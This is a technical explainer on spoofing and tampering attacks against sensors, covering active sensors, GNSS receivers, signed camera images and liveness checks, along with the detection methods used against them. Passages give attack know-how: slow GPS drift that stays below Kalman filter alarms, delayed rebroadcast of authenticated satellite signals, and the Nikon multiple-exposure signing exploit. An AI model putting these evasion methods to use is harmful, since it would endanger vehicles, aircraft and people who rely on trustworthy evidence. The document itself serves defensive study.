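Shoukry and colleagues tested PyCRA on a magnetic encoder, which measures wheel speed for anti-lock brakes. The sensor generates a magnetic field, a toothed ring on the wheel disturbs it, and the frequency of the disturbance gives the speed. In a simulation, a falsely slow reading from one rear wheel made a car braking on ice skid off the road. For the physical tests, the team mounted a ring from a Mazda RX-7 on a motor and used a second coil as the attacker. At 10,000 samples a second, PyCRA could reliably detect an attacker that took 500 to 700 microseconds to switch off. At 30,000 samples a second, it could reliably detect one that took 100 to 200 microseconds. According to the team's survey, commercial coils strong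 enough for the attack take much longer than 200 microseconds to switch off.

PyCRA can also recover the true speed. During a silence, only the true frequency fades as the model predicts, so the software discards the attacker's. When the attacker swept a false signal from 60 to just over 400 hertz, the estimate stayed at the true frequency of 71 hertz. This works only if the attacker takes 10 to 15 milliseconds to switch off. A faster attacker may still set off the alarm but leave too little evidence to reconstruct the speed, and the brakes would then need another source of speed data.

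The same test can catch an eavesdropper who transmits nothing. An RFID reader, the device that scans access cards, powers the card through a magnetic field. A second antenna listening nearby draws energy from that field, which changes the signal. In more than an hour of recordings, PyCRA detected the listening antenna every time it was close enough to pick up the exchange, so an attacker could not avoid detection by moving away and still eavesdrop.

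The 2016 version adds a "confusion phase" after each silence. The sensor starts transmitting again at a fraction of its normal strength and returns to full strength after a random wait. An attacker now has to pick out a weak signal from noise before resuming. Resuming too early means transmitting into the silence, and resuming too late gives the sensor some clean readings. Shoukry and colleagues proved that cutting the strength by a factor of β multiplies the attacker's delay by β², so a third of the strength means nine times the delay. If the attacker resumes too early with probability α at each challenge, the chance of exposure over K challenges is at least

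1 − (1 − α)^K

An attacker who slips only 1 percent of the time therefore has at least a 63 percent chance of exposure within 100 challenges.

### An attacker faster than the sensor

*Sampling Race* (Shin, Son and colleagues, 2016) showed that an attacker can evade PyCRA by acting quickly. A digital sensor samples its input at intervals, so it misses a false signal that dies away between two samples.

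*Sampling Race* describes a test of this attack on the drop counter of a medical infusion pump, which shines infrared light across the path of the falling drops. The attacking circuit, built from a cheap microcontroller and a few simple parts, detected the pump's light and switched off its own as soon as the pump's began to dim. By the paper's figures, this took as little as 2.8 microseconds. Shoukry and colleagues had said that a good microcontroller could take 200,000 samples a second, but samples at that rate are 5 microseconds apart. Catching this circuit would take more than 357,000 samples a second, and catching a faster one would take even more. The confusion phase and the residual check both fail if the attacker can switch off its signal between samples.

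Shin and colleagues concluded that no robust, general defence against spoofing of active sensors existed at the time. They seem right that PyCRA is not a general defence, although it was presented as one. The attacker's delay is real, but a sensor can use it only by sampling before it ends. This objection is weaker for the magnetic encoder results, because a large coil takes far longer to switch off than an infrared diode.

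Sensors that measure distance by delay get some extra protection, because a slow reaction shows up as distance. A circuit that waits for each LiDAR pulse and answers 2.8 microseconds later adds

300,000,000 m/s × 0.0000028 s / 2 = 420 m

which is beyond the range of most car LiDARs. That helps to explain why LiDAR attackers predict the pulses or fire so fast that they don't need to. (The pulse fingerprints on some newer LiDARs are another kind of unpredictable test.)

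The designer has to make the sampling interval shorter than the reaction time of the fastest plausible attacker, with some margin. Where that is impossible, *Sampling Race* suggests shielding the sensor and the measured object from outside signals, or adding sensors of other types. A light-proof cover can shield a drop counter, but nobody can enclose a radar and the road ahead of it.

### Sensor noise and replayed recordings

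PyCRA offers no protection when the attacker leaves the sensor alone and changes its data on the way to the computer. A defence against this attack can use the sensor's own noise. In *NoiSense*, Ahmed, Mathur and Ochoa (2017) found that tiny manufacturing differences give each sensor a recognisable pattern of noise. Their classifier, trained on 44 sensors of six types, identified individual sensors with 90 to 97 percent accuracy. Of these sensors, 21 came from a working water treatment and distribution facility.

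A replacement sensor has a different noise pattern, and a sensor stuck at a constant value has no noise. Spoofing from outside also changes the pattern, because it changes the energy that reaches the receiver. The method is less certain in a busy plant, where sloshing water adds noise that is hard to separate from the sensor's own. The team avoided this problem by recording the water-level sensors while the tanks were still.

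A replayed recording defeats the method because it contains the right sensor's noise. Stuxnet, malware that attacked industrial control systems, was designed to hide its sabotage from operators by replaying normal readings. Other passive checks also miss replays. *DynaMark* (2025), a paper on machine tool controllers, shows that consistently replayed readings are statistically indistinguishable from normal ones unless the controller adds a test signal. Ahmed and colleagues likewise had to add a challenge-response test to their method to deal with replay.

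### A secret term in the commands

When the system controls a machine, it can put the test signal into the machine's own movements. This is dynamic watermarking. The controller adds a small random number to each command and checks that the readings respond to it. *Dynamic Watermarking* (2016) writes the command at time t as

u_t = g_t + e_t

where g_t is what the control program calls for and e_t is the secret random term, which averages zero. Consider a machine with a single changing quantity x, such as its speed:

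x_{t+1} = a·x_t + b·(g_t + e_t) + w_t

Here a is how much of the present speed carries over to the next step, b is how strongly the machine responds to commands, and w_t is everything unpredictable, such as wind and bumps. The monitor receives a reading z_t, predicts the next reading from it and calculates the residual:

r_{t+1} = z_{t+1} − a·z_t − b·(g_t + e_t)

If the readings are honest, then z = x and everything cancels except w_t, which has nothing to do with the secret term. Now suppose an attacker replays a recording from τ steps ago. Substituting the old values gives

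r_{t+1} = b·(g_{t−τ} − g_t) + b·(e_{t−τ} − e_t) + w_{t−τ}

The recording contains the machine's response to the old secret term but not to the new one, so −b·e_t remains in the residual. The monitor multiplies each residual by e_t and averages the results. The average is near zero for genuine readings and about −b times the variance of the secret term for a replay. The attacker would have to know e_t to hide this difference. *On the invariance of risk-sensitive LQR gain under input randomization* (2026) uses the same residual for machines with many changing quantities.

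The secret term can be much smaller than the disturbances. Suppose b is 1, a coin toss sets e_t to +1 or −1, and the disturbances have a standard deviation of 5. After 400 commands, or 40 seconds at ten commands a second, the average will usually be within 0.5 of zero for genuine readings and about −1 for a replay. With a secret term half the size, the test would take four times as long.

A larger watermark exposes a replay sooner but makes the machine less steady. The usual compromise is to set how much performance the operator will give up, then choose the watermark that gives the best detection within that limit. *A Nonlinear Incremental Approach for Replay Attack Detection* (2026) extends this calculation to machines with nonlinear responses. Its optimised watermarks improved detection at every noise level tested, though only in simulations.

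Readings can pass the test and still be wrong, because the test only checks that they respond to the commands. Suppose an attacker adds a fixed offset c to the live readings. The residual becomes w_t + c·(1 − a), which doesn't correlate with e_t. If x is the position of a robot on a track, a equals 1, because the robot stays where it is unless something moves it. The residual is then just w_t once the offset is in place, the same as without an attack. An attacker who introduces the offset gradually enough could hide the change in the noise. This is the linear blind spot that Pasqualetti and colleagues described, and no choice of secret term removes it.

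A road experiment suggests that a watermark added to a car's brake commands can still be detected in radar measurements of the car's speed. *A Dynamic Watermarking Technique for Matching Communication Addresses with Cars* (2025) describes a test in which a self-driving car added secret terms to its brake commands while a roadside radar measured its speed and that of a human-driven car. The self-driving car's speeds matched the secret terms more closely than the other car's did. The test was designed to identify which car on the radar was sending which radio messages, so it did not include an attacker, and there were only two cars to choose between.

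Cameras are harder to test this way because the monitor has to predict how a command will change a whole picture. *Dynamic Watermarking and Action-Conditioned Latent Dynamics for Secure Vision-Based Controllers* (2026) describes a system that compresses each image into a short list of numbers and learns how commands change that list. A detector adds up the prediction errors over time. If they persist, the system switches to a controller that stops the machine without using the camera. The test therefore depends partly on how well a trained model predicts images.

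### Coded light

A camera that isn't part of a moving machine can still be tested this way if someone controls the light. In *Noise-Coded Illumination*, Michael, Hao and colleagues (2025) made lamps and screens flicker slightly in a secret random pattern. Any camera in the room, even a stranger's, records the flicker, and an analyst who knows the pattern can later check the video for tampering.

The brightness of one point in the picture at time t is

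y(t) = (l + c(t))·r + n(t)

where l is the lamp's steady brightness, c(t) is the secret flicker, r is the share of the lamp's light that reaches the camera from that point, and n(t) is noise. To recover r, the analyst multiplies each frame by the code, adds up the results and divides by the sum of the squared code:

r ≈ Σ c(t)·y(t) / Σ c(t)²

Suppose the lamp's brightness is 100, the code runs +1, −1, +1, −1, and a real object has an r of 0.5. Without noise, the camera records 50.5, 49.5, 50.5 and 49.5. The first sum is 2 and the second is 4, so their ratio is 0.5, which matches r. If a forger pasted in an object at a steady brightness of 50, its first sum would be zero. Repeating the calculation for every point produces a "code image", which shows the scene as that lamp alone would light it. In this image, the pasted object is black and casts no shadow from the lamp.

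The code also works as a timestamp, because each stretch of video matches one stretch of the pattern. A cut makes the code jump, and the size of the jump shows how much time is missing. In a staged television interview, the team spliced in answers from an earlier sound check to make the guest seem to favour fake campaign videos. The code showed that the answers were recorded before the questions.

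Michael and colleagues tested the method in nine real settings, including a public event where nobody in an audience of more than 100 noticed the flicker. A lamp costing less than 50 dollars could produce the flicker with a modified dimming circuit. They kept the flicker between 2 and 9 hertz, because slower changes can trigger a camera's automatic exposure and ordinary frame rates cannot capture much faster ones.

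Daylight makes the code harder to detect because light is noisy, and the noise grows with the square root of the brightness. At a fixed exposure, 100 times as much light from other sources makes the noise ten times as large, while the coded part stays the same. Averaging would need 100 times as many frames to make up for this, or 25 minutes of video instead of the 15 seconds a typical analysis uses. In the outdoor test, sunlight kept the team from matching the whole picture to the code. They succeeded by relying on shaded patches, but the code image was still unreliable in some sunlit areas.

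The method also gets little usable signal from dark surfaces, overexposed areas and places where things move constantly. Daytime driving combines several of these conditions, because a car's cameras record a sunlit scene that is always moving.

Some edits go undetected even in good conditions. If a forger darkens a jacket by multiplying its pixels by a fixed amount, the steady light and the flicker shrink together, as they would for a darker jacket. A printed photograph held up in the room would also reflect the code. If the code leaks, a forger still has to work out how each coded lamp would have lit the fake object, which is harder than faking one ordinary picture. The simpler attacks that the team tried with knowledge of the method tended to leave visible errors, though later attackers may do better.

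In *Towards Imperceptible Watermarking Via Environment Illumination for Consumer Cameras*, Kawachi, Nakamura and colleagues (2025) vary the light's mix of colours instead of its brightness. People barely notice the change, but an ordinary camera recording 30 to 60 frames a second can detect it. A ten-second clip carries 128 bits, enough for a short label but far too few for a picture of the scene.

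In a video call, the screen already shines light on the speaker. Michael and colleagues describe a 2022 method by Gerstner and Farid in which a patch of the screen changes colour during the call, and software looks for the changing tint in the video. Software faking the caller's face live would have to add the right tint at the right time. But the fake's operator can see the screen too, so the colour is secret only until it appears. After that, as in the sampling race, the test depends on how quickly and convincingly the faking software can respond.

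A live relay, in which an attacker passes on a genuine response in real time, is even harder to catch. *MoSign* (2026), which hides a changing code in the movements of virtual-reality users, rejected every recording from outside a tolerance of roughly ten seconds, but it does not try to stop live relays. It notes that the same is true of any challenge-response test.

*Moiré Video Authentication* (2026) may offer a substitute for a special lamp in scenes that nobody can light, such as a street filmed by a passer-by. It uses a small grating whose striped interference pattern shifts as the camera moves. The test checks that the pattern and the rest of the video stay physically linked, and a forger would have to reproduce that link. Someone still has to place a grating in the camera's view.

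## Signed satellite signals and signed camera images

Some attackers leave a sensor alone and alter its data on the way to the computer. If the data carry a digital signature, the computer can detect the change. The sender uses a secret key to compute a short code from the data, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the code fits the data. If even one bit has changed, the check fails.

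A signature on a photograph directly supports only the claim that a particular camera produced the file. Suppose someone offers a signed photograph as evidence that a street was flooded last Tuesday. The signature supports the date only if a trustworthy clock supplied it, because a signature stays valid however long someone keeps the file. The signature doesn't show by itself that the street was flooded, because the camera would also sign a picture of a flood on a television.

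### How a receiver finds its position

A GNSS receiver works out where it is from the times at which satellite signals arrive. Each satellite broadcasts its orbit and the moment its signal left. A GPS signal takes about 65 to 85 milliseconds to reach the ground, and an error of one microsecond in that time adds 300 metres to the distance. The satellites carry atomic clocks but the receiver does not, so the receiver also has to solve for its own clock error, b. For each satellite,

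c × (arrival time − departure time) = distance to the satellite + c × b

where c is the speed of light. Three coordinates and b make four unknowns, so the receiver needs at least four satellites.

A simpler case shows how false timing shifts the answer. Put a transmitter at each end of a straight road of length L, and a receiver x metres from the left end. If both signals leave at time zero, they arrive at

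t_left = x/c + b

t_right = (L − x)/c + b

Subtracting one from the other removes b and gives

x = (L + c × (t_left − t_right)) / 2

If an attacker delays the left signal by two microseconds, the receiver calculates a position 300 metres too far to the right. Delaying both signals by two microseconds does not change the calculated position, but makes the receiver's clock seem two microseconds wrong. With real satellites, too, delays change the calculated position unless they are equal for every signal, in which case they affect only the calculated clock error.

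### Interference with aircraft and ships

Airlines' reports of jamming were 67 percent higher in 2025 than in 2023, and their reports of GPS spoofing were 193 percent higher, according to IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association. Reports depend partly on how diligently crews file them, so data recorded by the aircraft are a useful check. IATA's *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026) gives a provisional rate of 57.1 losses of GPS signal per 1,000 flights in 2025, compared with 56.1 in 2024 and 39.9 in 2023. Spoofing may still have increased between 2024 and 2025, because a receiver that has locked onto a false signal may not register a loss. IATA is still developing a way to measure spoofing from these recordings.

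Crews usually notice jamming at once, because their systems stop receiving satellite signals. Under spoofing, the display shows a wrong position that looks normal. The ground proximity warning system compares that position with a map of the terrain, so the error can trigger a warning to pull up when the plane is at a safe height. Pilots get these false alarms often enough that the president of their international federation worries they will stop trusting the system (Hunt, 2026, *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits*). In a sample of about 370,000 flights, IATA found that receivers exposed to interference often took more than 30 minutes to recover after it ended.

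In November 2026, Dutch air traffic control confirmed that seven aircraft bound for Schiphol had reported disrupted GPS, probably because of jamming. IO+'s *GPS disruption affects dozens of aircraft over the Netherlands* (2026) adds that the tracking site GPSwise counted around fifty affected aircraft in the same twenty minutes. The count of seven covered only Schiphol arrivals, but the gap suggests that counting reports can miss many affected aircraft. All seven landed safely using other navigation equipment.

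Official figures for shipping are harder to find. On 3 May 2026, JMIC (2026), a multinational naval centre that advises merchant ships, described interference around the Strait of Hormuz as sporadic and below its March level, but gave no number. An expert witness told the UK Parliament that jamming had affected 970 ships a day in the strait in June 2026, according to The National's *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming* (2026). These cannot all have been ships passing through, because *Voluntary Reporting Area Overview* (2026), from UKMTO, the British office that monitors the area, implies only about 640 complete transits in the 30 days to early July, not counting ships that had switched off their tracking transponders. The witness may have included ships at anchor in the Gulf or mistaken the year.

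A ship's transponder also broadcasts its GNSS position to other ships, which spreads the error. Inside GNSS's *GNSS Interference Complicates Navigation as Hormuz Shipping Disruption Deepens* reported that during the war with Iran, ships appeared on tracking maps at airports and on top of a nuclear power plant. An error of a few hundred metres in a narrow channel is much harder to spot than these obvious ones. The director of the Royal Institute of Navigation, quoted in Yachting Monthly's *Navigating blind*, attributes two groundings and a collision in 2025 to GNSS interference, and expects them to cost about 100 million dollars in total.

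### Galileo's delayed keys

Galileo, the European Union's satellite navigation system, now lets receivers use Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) to check that its messages are genuine. Each satellite can devote only 40 bits to OSNMA every two seconds. At that rate, an ordinary 512-bit digital signature would take almost 26 seconds to send, and losing any part of it would make it useless. Galileo therefore signs very little in the ordinary way and relies mostly on short codes, called tags. It releases the key to each tag only after receivers have the tag.

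A satellite first broadcasts its navigation data, which include its orbit and clock corrections. It then sends a tag computed from those data and a key, K, that is still secret:

tag = first 40 bits of MAC(K, data)

A message authentication code (MAC) is a function whose output, called a tag, nobody can predict without the key. A forger who guesses the tag has a one in 2^40 chance of being right, or about one in 1.1 trillion. The receiver stores the data and the tag but cannot check them until it has the key. According to *Galileo OSNMA* (Fernandez-Hernandez, 2025), the satellites disclose the key 30 seconds later for most data. The receiver then computes the tag itself and compares it with the stored one. If they match, the data came from Galileo and nobody has altered them.

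The receiver must also make sure that the key itself is genuine, and for this it uses a one-way chain. The operator starts with a random key, K_N, and applies a function F again and again:

K_(N−1) = F(K_N), K_(N−2) = F(K_(N−1)), and so on down to K_0

F is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The satellites release the keys in the opposite order, starting at the K_0 end. Suppose a receiver already trusts K_4, misses two keys and then receives K_7. It applies F three times, and K_7 is genuine if the result is K_4. An attacker who receives K_7 can compute every earlier key in the same way, but not K_8, which protects the tags now being broadcast. Only K_0 needs an ordinary digital signature, which the receiver checks with Galileo's public key.

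Authenticating signals this way depends on the receiver's clock. Once a key is public, anyone can use it to make valid tags for false data, so the receiver can trust a tag only if it arrived before its key was released. The European Union's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) Receiver Guidelines* (2024) therefore require the receiver to know Galileo's time to within 15 seconds. A receiver whose clock is accurate only to within 165 seconds can still use special tags whose keys are released five minutes later than usual. The receiver should not simply take the time from the satellite signals, because a spoofer might be sending them. *Practical Spoofing Attacks against Galileo OSNMA with Time-Synchronization Manipulation* (2025) covers attacks that exploit this weakness.

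OSNMA became operational on 24 July 2025. Since December 2025, every newly registered truck and bus in the EU has had to carry a tachograph (the device that logs driving time) that supports OSNMA. The European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026) also lists uses in timing equipment for critical infrastructure and in chips for wearables, and mentions plans to authenticate GPS data.

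### Genuine messages that arrive late

The tag protects the message's content but not its arrival time, which the receiver also needs. An attacker can pick up genuine Galileo signals and rebroadcast them slightly late. The data are unchanged, so the tags still match.

If the attacker delays all the signals equally, the receiver calculates the position of the attacker's antenna, because the signals keep the relative timing they had there. An attacker who delays each satellite's signal by a different amount can choose the position. Motallebighomi, Sathaye and colleagues (2022), in *Cryptography Is Not Enough*, moved a receiver's calculated position by almost 4,000 kilometres this way without changing any message. Their equipment added a delay of less than 24 milliseconds, far too short for a 30-second key delay to expose. They tested conventional signals and receivers that did not check signatures,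 and they assumed a receiver with no other defences against spoofing, so they did not test the attack against a well-designed OSNMA receiver. But better cryptography for the message would not remove the weakness, because the tag does not cover the signal's arrival time.

The EU guidelines state that a position computed from authenticated data "cannot be considered authenticated", because the receiver has not verified its distances to the satellites. The position may therefore depend on an attacker even though the orbit data come from Galileo.

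OSNMA makes rebroadcasting riskier because its tags and newly released keys are unpredictable. To keep the added delay very small, an attacker has to start transmitting each bit before receiving all of it, and will get the start of some bits wrong. A receiver can look for these errors. *Detection of Replay Attacks to GNSS based on Partial Correlations* (2020) calculated that a receiver could gather enough unpredictable bits to detect a replay in 15 or 60 seconds, depending on the assumptions, while the attacker would need 260 or 2,710 seconds to disguise it.

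Other checks use the signal's physical properties. Real satellites are spread across the sky, so a receiver with several antennas can flag possible spoofing if every signal comes from one direction. It can also check for abnormal signal strength, sudden jumps in position, or disagreement with inertial sensors, which measure the vehicle's motion.

Galileo's planned Signal Authentication Service will protect the ranging signal as well as the message. Satellites will encrypt the rapid code that receivers use to time one of their signals, and users will download pieces of that code over the internet in a form that only a future OSNMA key can unlock. A receiver can then record the signal, wait for the key and check that the recording contains the right code. An attacker who doesn't know the code in advance will find it much harder to isolate and delay one satellite's signal, but could still rebroadcast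 all the signals together with the genuine code intact. Engineers began testing encrypted signals in December 2025, according to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Signal Authentication Service underway*. Fernandez-Hernandez expects the first operational service after 2027.

### Signing a photograph

Camera makers have a common standard for signing pictures, published by the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology, camera and media companies. After the camera's software turns the sensor's reading into an image file, the camera computes a hash of the file, a fingerprint that is typically 256 bits long. It puts the hash in a record with details such as the camera model and the time, then signs the record with a private key. The key should be kept in protected hardware that can sign with it but will not release it. A certificate links the matching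 public key to the manufacturer, and the signed record is normally stored inside the image file.

Changing one pixel changes about half the bits of the hash, so a checking program that recomputes it will find a mismatch. However, an editing program that supports C2PA can add a second record that describes the edit, gives the hash of the new version and refers back to the camera's record. The program signs this second record with its own key. A reader could then learn that somebody cropped and brightened the picture, provided that the program described the edits accurately. A program that doesn't support the standard will usually invalidate the record or remove it, and a screenshot has no record to begin with. A missing record is therefore poor evidence of forgery, since most genuine pictures have none either.

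The signature protects only what the hash covers. Canon Rumors' *Nikon Temporarily Suspends Z6III Content Credential Program* relays a claim that on one Nikon camera, a user could change some embedded camera settings without invalidating the signature. If so, the hash did not cover those settings, and a reader who saw "verified" next to them would be misled.

The date also needs separate evidence, because a camera's owner can usually set its clock. An outside server can sign the hash together with its arrival time, which shows that the picture existed by then but not how much earlier it was taken. A verifier can rule out an old picture only if the scene contains something nobody could have known beforehand, such as the coded light described in the previous section.

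### The Nikon flaw

Nikon added C2PA signing to its Z6III camera in a firmware update in August 2025, mainly for news organisations. About a week later, a user named Adam Horshack found a way to make the camera sign pictures it had not taken. Nikon Rumors published his report on 3 September in *Major vulnerability in Nikon’s C2PA feature on the Z6 III* (2025).

Horshack used the camera's multiple-exposure feature, which blends several pictures into one and can take the first from a file on the memory card. He used a second Z6III, which had no signing certificate, to photograph a graphic reading "Hacked by Horshack!" and then moved the card to the signing camera. He used that photo as the first exposure and took the second with the lens cap on. The black frame didn't change the picture, so the result was the original graphic with a valid signature. According to Videomaker's *Nikon announces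 temporary suspension of its Authenticity Service*, the image passed the online checker of the Content Authenticity Initiative, a group that promotes the standard.

He then showed that no photograph was needed. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) describes how he converted an AI-generated picture of a pug flying a plane into Nikon's raw format and got the camera to sign it. The signed picture was a direct digital copy, made without light from any scene.

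*Content Inauthentication* points out that the camera did not check where the base image came from, so it signed whatever came out of its image processing. Nobody had broken the cryptography or stolen the key. The designers seem to have assumed that everything in the final picture had come through the lens, but an ordinary creative feature made that assumption false. A camera could avoid the problem by not signing blends that use a stored file, or by signing them with a statement that they contain one.

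Nikon confirmed an issue on 5 September and said it had "temporarily suspended" the service while it worked on a solution. The notice, quoted in PetaPixel's *Nikon Suspends C2PA Functionality on the Z6 III Due to Authentication Issue* (2025), did not identify the flaw. Users could no longer install new certificates, but cameras that already had one could still sign images. Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* reports that Nikon later announced it would revoke every certificate it had issued.

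Revoking a certificate works only if the checking programs look for the revocation. Some sites went on accepting the false pictures, according to heise online's *Photo news*. Revocation also casts doubt on every photograph signed with the certificate, which may include genuine ones.

### Photographs of screens and virtual cameras

A signing camera that works perfectly can still photograph a screen. The signature is valid, and the error is in how someone interprets the picture, as with the photograph of a cyclist on a van.

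A screen often leaves traces. Its grid of pixels can interfere with the grid on the camera's sensor and produce moiré, a pattern of broad bands. If the screen's rows fall on the sensor at 0.95 rows per sensor row, the two grids drift in and out of step at a rate of

1 − 0.95 = 0.05 cycles per row

which gives a band every 20 rows. But slightly blurring the picture can remove the bands, and so can choosing a different distance. Depth is harder to fake. A street has objects at many distances, while every point on a flat screen half a metre away is about half a metre away. A camera that measures depth can include the measurements in the signed record, and some of Sony's cameras for news photographers do this. Depth is less help with scenes that really are flat or far away, such as a document or a distant skyline, and a determined forger could build a model in relief.

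Someone can fake their appearance on a video call or in an online identity check without using a camera. A virtual camera is a program that the operating system lists as a webcam. It has harmless uses, such as blurring the background, but it can also supply a recording or a computer-generated face when the video call or identity-check software reads the next frame. No light reaches any sensor, so the frames carry no trace of a screen, and a test that looks for moiré or a flat surface won't detect the fake.

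Signatures could help more here than with screens. The bank could send a fresh random number and require a hardware key inside the camera to sign each frame together with that number. It could then reject video from a virtual camera, which would lack the key, and old recordings, which would lack the number. Ordinary webcams don't sign frames this way, so services instead check the camera's name, its driver, or whether someone has tampered with the phone's operating system. A person who controls the whole computer can fake at least some of these. Even if frames were signed, an attacker could still hold a screen in front of a genuine camera.

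### Checking for a live person

Identity checks also test whether a live person is in front of the camera. In an active check, the user has to do something, such as turn their head or read out random digits. Passive checks analyse ordinary pictures for signs of a print, screen or mask. An active check, like the changing screen colour in the previous section, defeats a simple recording but may not stop software that animates a false face in real time.

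The main test standard is ISO/IEC 30107-3, whose current edition dates from 2023. It covers attacks made in front of the camera and uses two error rates:

attack error rate = attacks accepted as genuine / attacks attempted

genuine-user error rate = genuine users flagged as attacks / genuine attempts

Testers calculate the attack rate separately for each kind of attack. Suppose a system accepts 10 of 1,000 printed photographs and 30 of 100 masks. The combined error rate is 3.6 percent, but masks succeed 30 percent of the time. The rate at which the system rejects genuine users also matters, because a system can stop every attack by rejecting everybody. If that rate is 2 percent, a bank that checks a million honest customers would wrongly flag 20,000.

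A perfect test result also needs careful reading. If a laboratory makes 150 attempts with one kind of mask and all of them fail, the true success rate could still be 2 percent, since the chance of 150 failures in a row would then be

0.98^150 ≈ 0.05

or about one in twenty. And the result applies only to the kinds of attack that the laboratory tried. In 2023, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published tests of 82 passive detection programs. Some reliably caught two or three kinds of attack, but none caught them all.

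Virtual cameras need a different test because they bypass the physical camera, where testers present attacks under ISO/IEC 30107-3. A European technical specification, CEN/TS 18099, has covered injected images and video since 2024. A system can do well under one and fail under the other, so a claim that a product has "passed liveness testing" means little unless the seller names the standard, the kinds of attack and both error rates.

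## Checking sensors against each other

Signatures and test signals check one sensor at a time. Most vehicles carry several sensors, so their software can also compare the readings with one another and with what physics allows. To go undetected, a false reading then has to fit all the others, which is much harder to arrange. But the comparison helps only if enough of the other readings are correct, and the readings alone cannot show how many are.

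### Predicting the next reading

Many vehicles estimate their position with a Kalman filter, which predicts the vehicle's next state and then corrects the prediction with a new measurement. The filter also calculates how large its errors are likely to be, which makes it useful for catching false readings.

Suppose the filter places a car 100 metres along a road and the wheel sensors show a speed of 20 metres per second. One second later, the filter predicts a position of 120 metres. If y is the satellite reading, the residual is

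r = y − 120

Whether a residual of five metres is suspicious depends on how accurate the reading and the prediction usually are. If the prediction has a standard deviation of 1.5 metres and the reading one of 2 metres, the variances add:

S = 1.5² + 2² = 6.25

Honest residuals should therefore have a standard deviation of √6.25, or 2.5 metres. A common test raises an alarm when

r² / S > 9

which means a residual of more than three standard deviations, or 7.5 metres. A reading of 123 metres scores 1.44 and passes. A reading of 132 metres scores 23 and fails.

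When a reading passes, the filter moves its estimate part of the way towards it:

new estimate = prediction + K × r, where K = 1.5² / S = 0.36

A slow attack exploits this correction. Suppose a spoofer shifts the satellite position by an extra half metre every second. The filter follows, and each new prediction starts from the shifted estimate. The residual stops growing once the correction keeps pace with the drift:

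0.36 × r = 0.5, so r ≈ 1.4 metres

That is far below the alarm level of 7.5 metres. After a minute, the readings are 30 metres off, the filter's estimate is about 29 metres off, and the attack has not triggered an alarm.

Averaging the residuals helps because random errors tend to cancel, leaving the steady drift. In this example, a steady residual of 1.4 metres would stand out by three standard deviations after about 29 readings, when the false position is about 15 metres off. A slower drift of 10 centimetres a second would produce a larger error of 73 metres before detection, but the attacker would have to sustain it for about 12 minutes. Zhang and colleagues note that GPS spoofing often starts with small errors and increases them to get past Kalman filters, and that sustaining the false signal is the attacker's main difficulty.

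The same weakness appears when a vehicle finds its position by matching successive LiDAR scans. To avoid bad matches, the software ignores pairs of points that are too far apart. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that adds a false wall moving between 1 and 50 metres from the sensor. The wall did the most damage when it moved just slowly enough for the software to accept it. With a limit of one metre, the worst speed was 9.8 metres per second, or 0.98 metres per scan at ten scans a second, and with a limit of half a metre it was 4.9 metres per second. Across three programs in simulation, moving walls caused position errors of at least three metres in 87.2 percent of trials, compared with 22.8 percent for a stationary wall.

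### Alarms when attacks are rare

Even without an attack, a threshold of three standard deviations flags about 0.27 percent of readings if the errors follow a bell curve. At one reading a second, that is a false alarm about every six minutes. A higher threshold causes fewer false alarms but lets attackers shift readings further without being detected.

Even a detector that sounds excellent can produce mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose there is an attack in one of every 10,000 cases, and a detector catches 99 percent of attacks and wrongly flags 1 percent of honest cases. In a million cases, it catches 99 of the 100 attacks and raises 9,999 false alarms. The share of alarms that are real is

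99 / (99 + 9,999) ≈ 0.0098

or about 1 percent. If the car made an emergency stop at every alarm, about 99 stops in 100 would be unnecessary.

A second check with the same error rates would raise the share to about half among cases that fail both, and a third would raise it to 99 percent among cases that fail all three. These figures hold only if the checks err independently. If heavy rain sets off all three, the second and third add little information. A sensible response to a single alarm would therefore be mild, such as slowing down slightly or giving the suspect sensor less weight while other checks run.

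### Limiting how many sensors can be false

When several sensors measure the same distance, software can look for a value that enough of them support. Suppose three sensors measure the distance to a wall, and each gives a range that should contain the true value:

- [19, 21] metres
- [20, 22] metres
- [30, 32] metres

At most one of the three ranges is false. Averaging their midpoints gives 24 metres, which is outside all three. Marzullo's method finds where at least n − f ranges overlap, where n is the number of sensors and f is the largest number that could be false. Here n − f is 2. The first two ranges overlap between 20 and 21 metres and the third overlaps neither, so the result is [20, 21].

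If there are several such overlaps, the method returns the smallest range that contains them all. *Doubly Optimal Secure Multicasting* (2011) states that this range is guaranteed to contain the true value as long as at most f sensors are false. This is because the true value lies in every correct sensor's range, and at least n − f sensors are correct.

An attacker can still make the result less precise. If the false sensor reports [0, 100], its range contains both honest ranges, and the result widens to [19, 22], which is wider than either of them. With four sensors and only one false, the result is never wider than the widest honest range. Each end of the result must lie in at least three ranges, and so in at least two of the three honest ones. Any two pairs of honest ranges share at least one range, so at least one honest range contains both ends. The same argument works whenever fewer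 than a third of the sensors are false. In a simulation with ten sensors, *Optimal Fault-Tolerant Data Fusion in Sensor Networks* (2022) found that Marzullo's method performed well as long as no more than a third were faulty.

The result can also jump when one sensor's range shifts slightly. If the third sensor reports [22, 24], it touches the second range at a single point and the method returns [20, 22]. If the third range shifts by 10 centimetres to [22.1, 24.1], the result shrinks to [20, 21]. A variant by Schmid and Schossmaier takes the (f + 1)th largest left end and the (f + 1)th smallest right end. It gives [20, 22] in both cases, which is less precise but steadier.

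Sensors on a vehicle often measure different things, so we cannot check them against each other just by overlapping their ranges. *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks* (Shoukry and Tabuada, 2013) addresses this case for a system that follows linear equations and has no measurement noise. An attacker controls up to s of the sensors and can make them report anything. The system is observable if its sensor readings over time are enough to work out its state, such as its position and speed. The paper proves that the state can be recovered despite the attack if and only if the system stays observable after any 2s sensors are removed.

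The condition involves 2s sensors because two different states might explain the same readings, with a different group of s sensors giving false readings in each case. The readings from the sensors outside both groups would then have to fit both states, which is impossible if those sensors are always enough to determine the state. If they aren't, an attacker can produce readings that fit both states.

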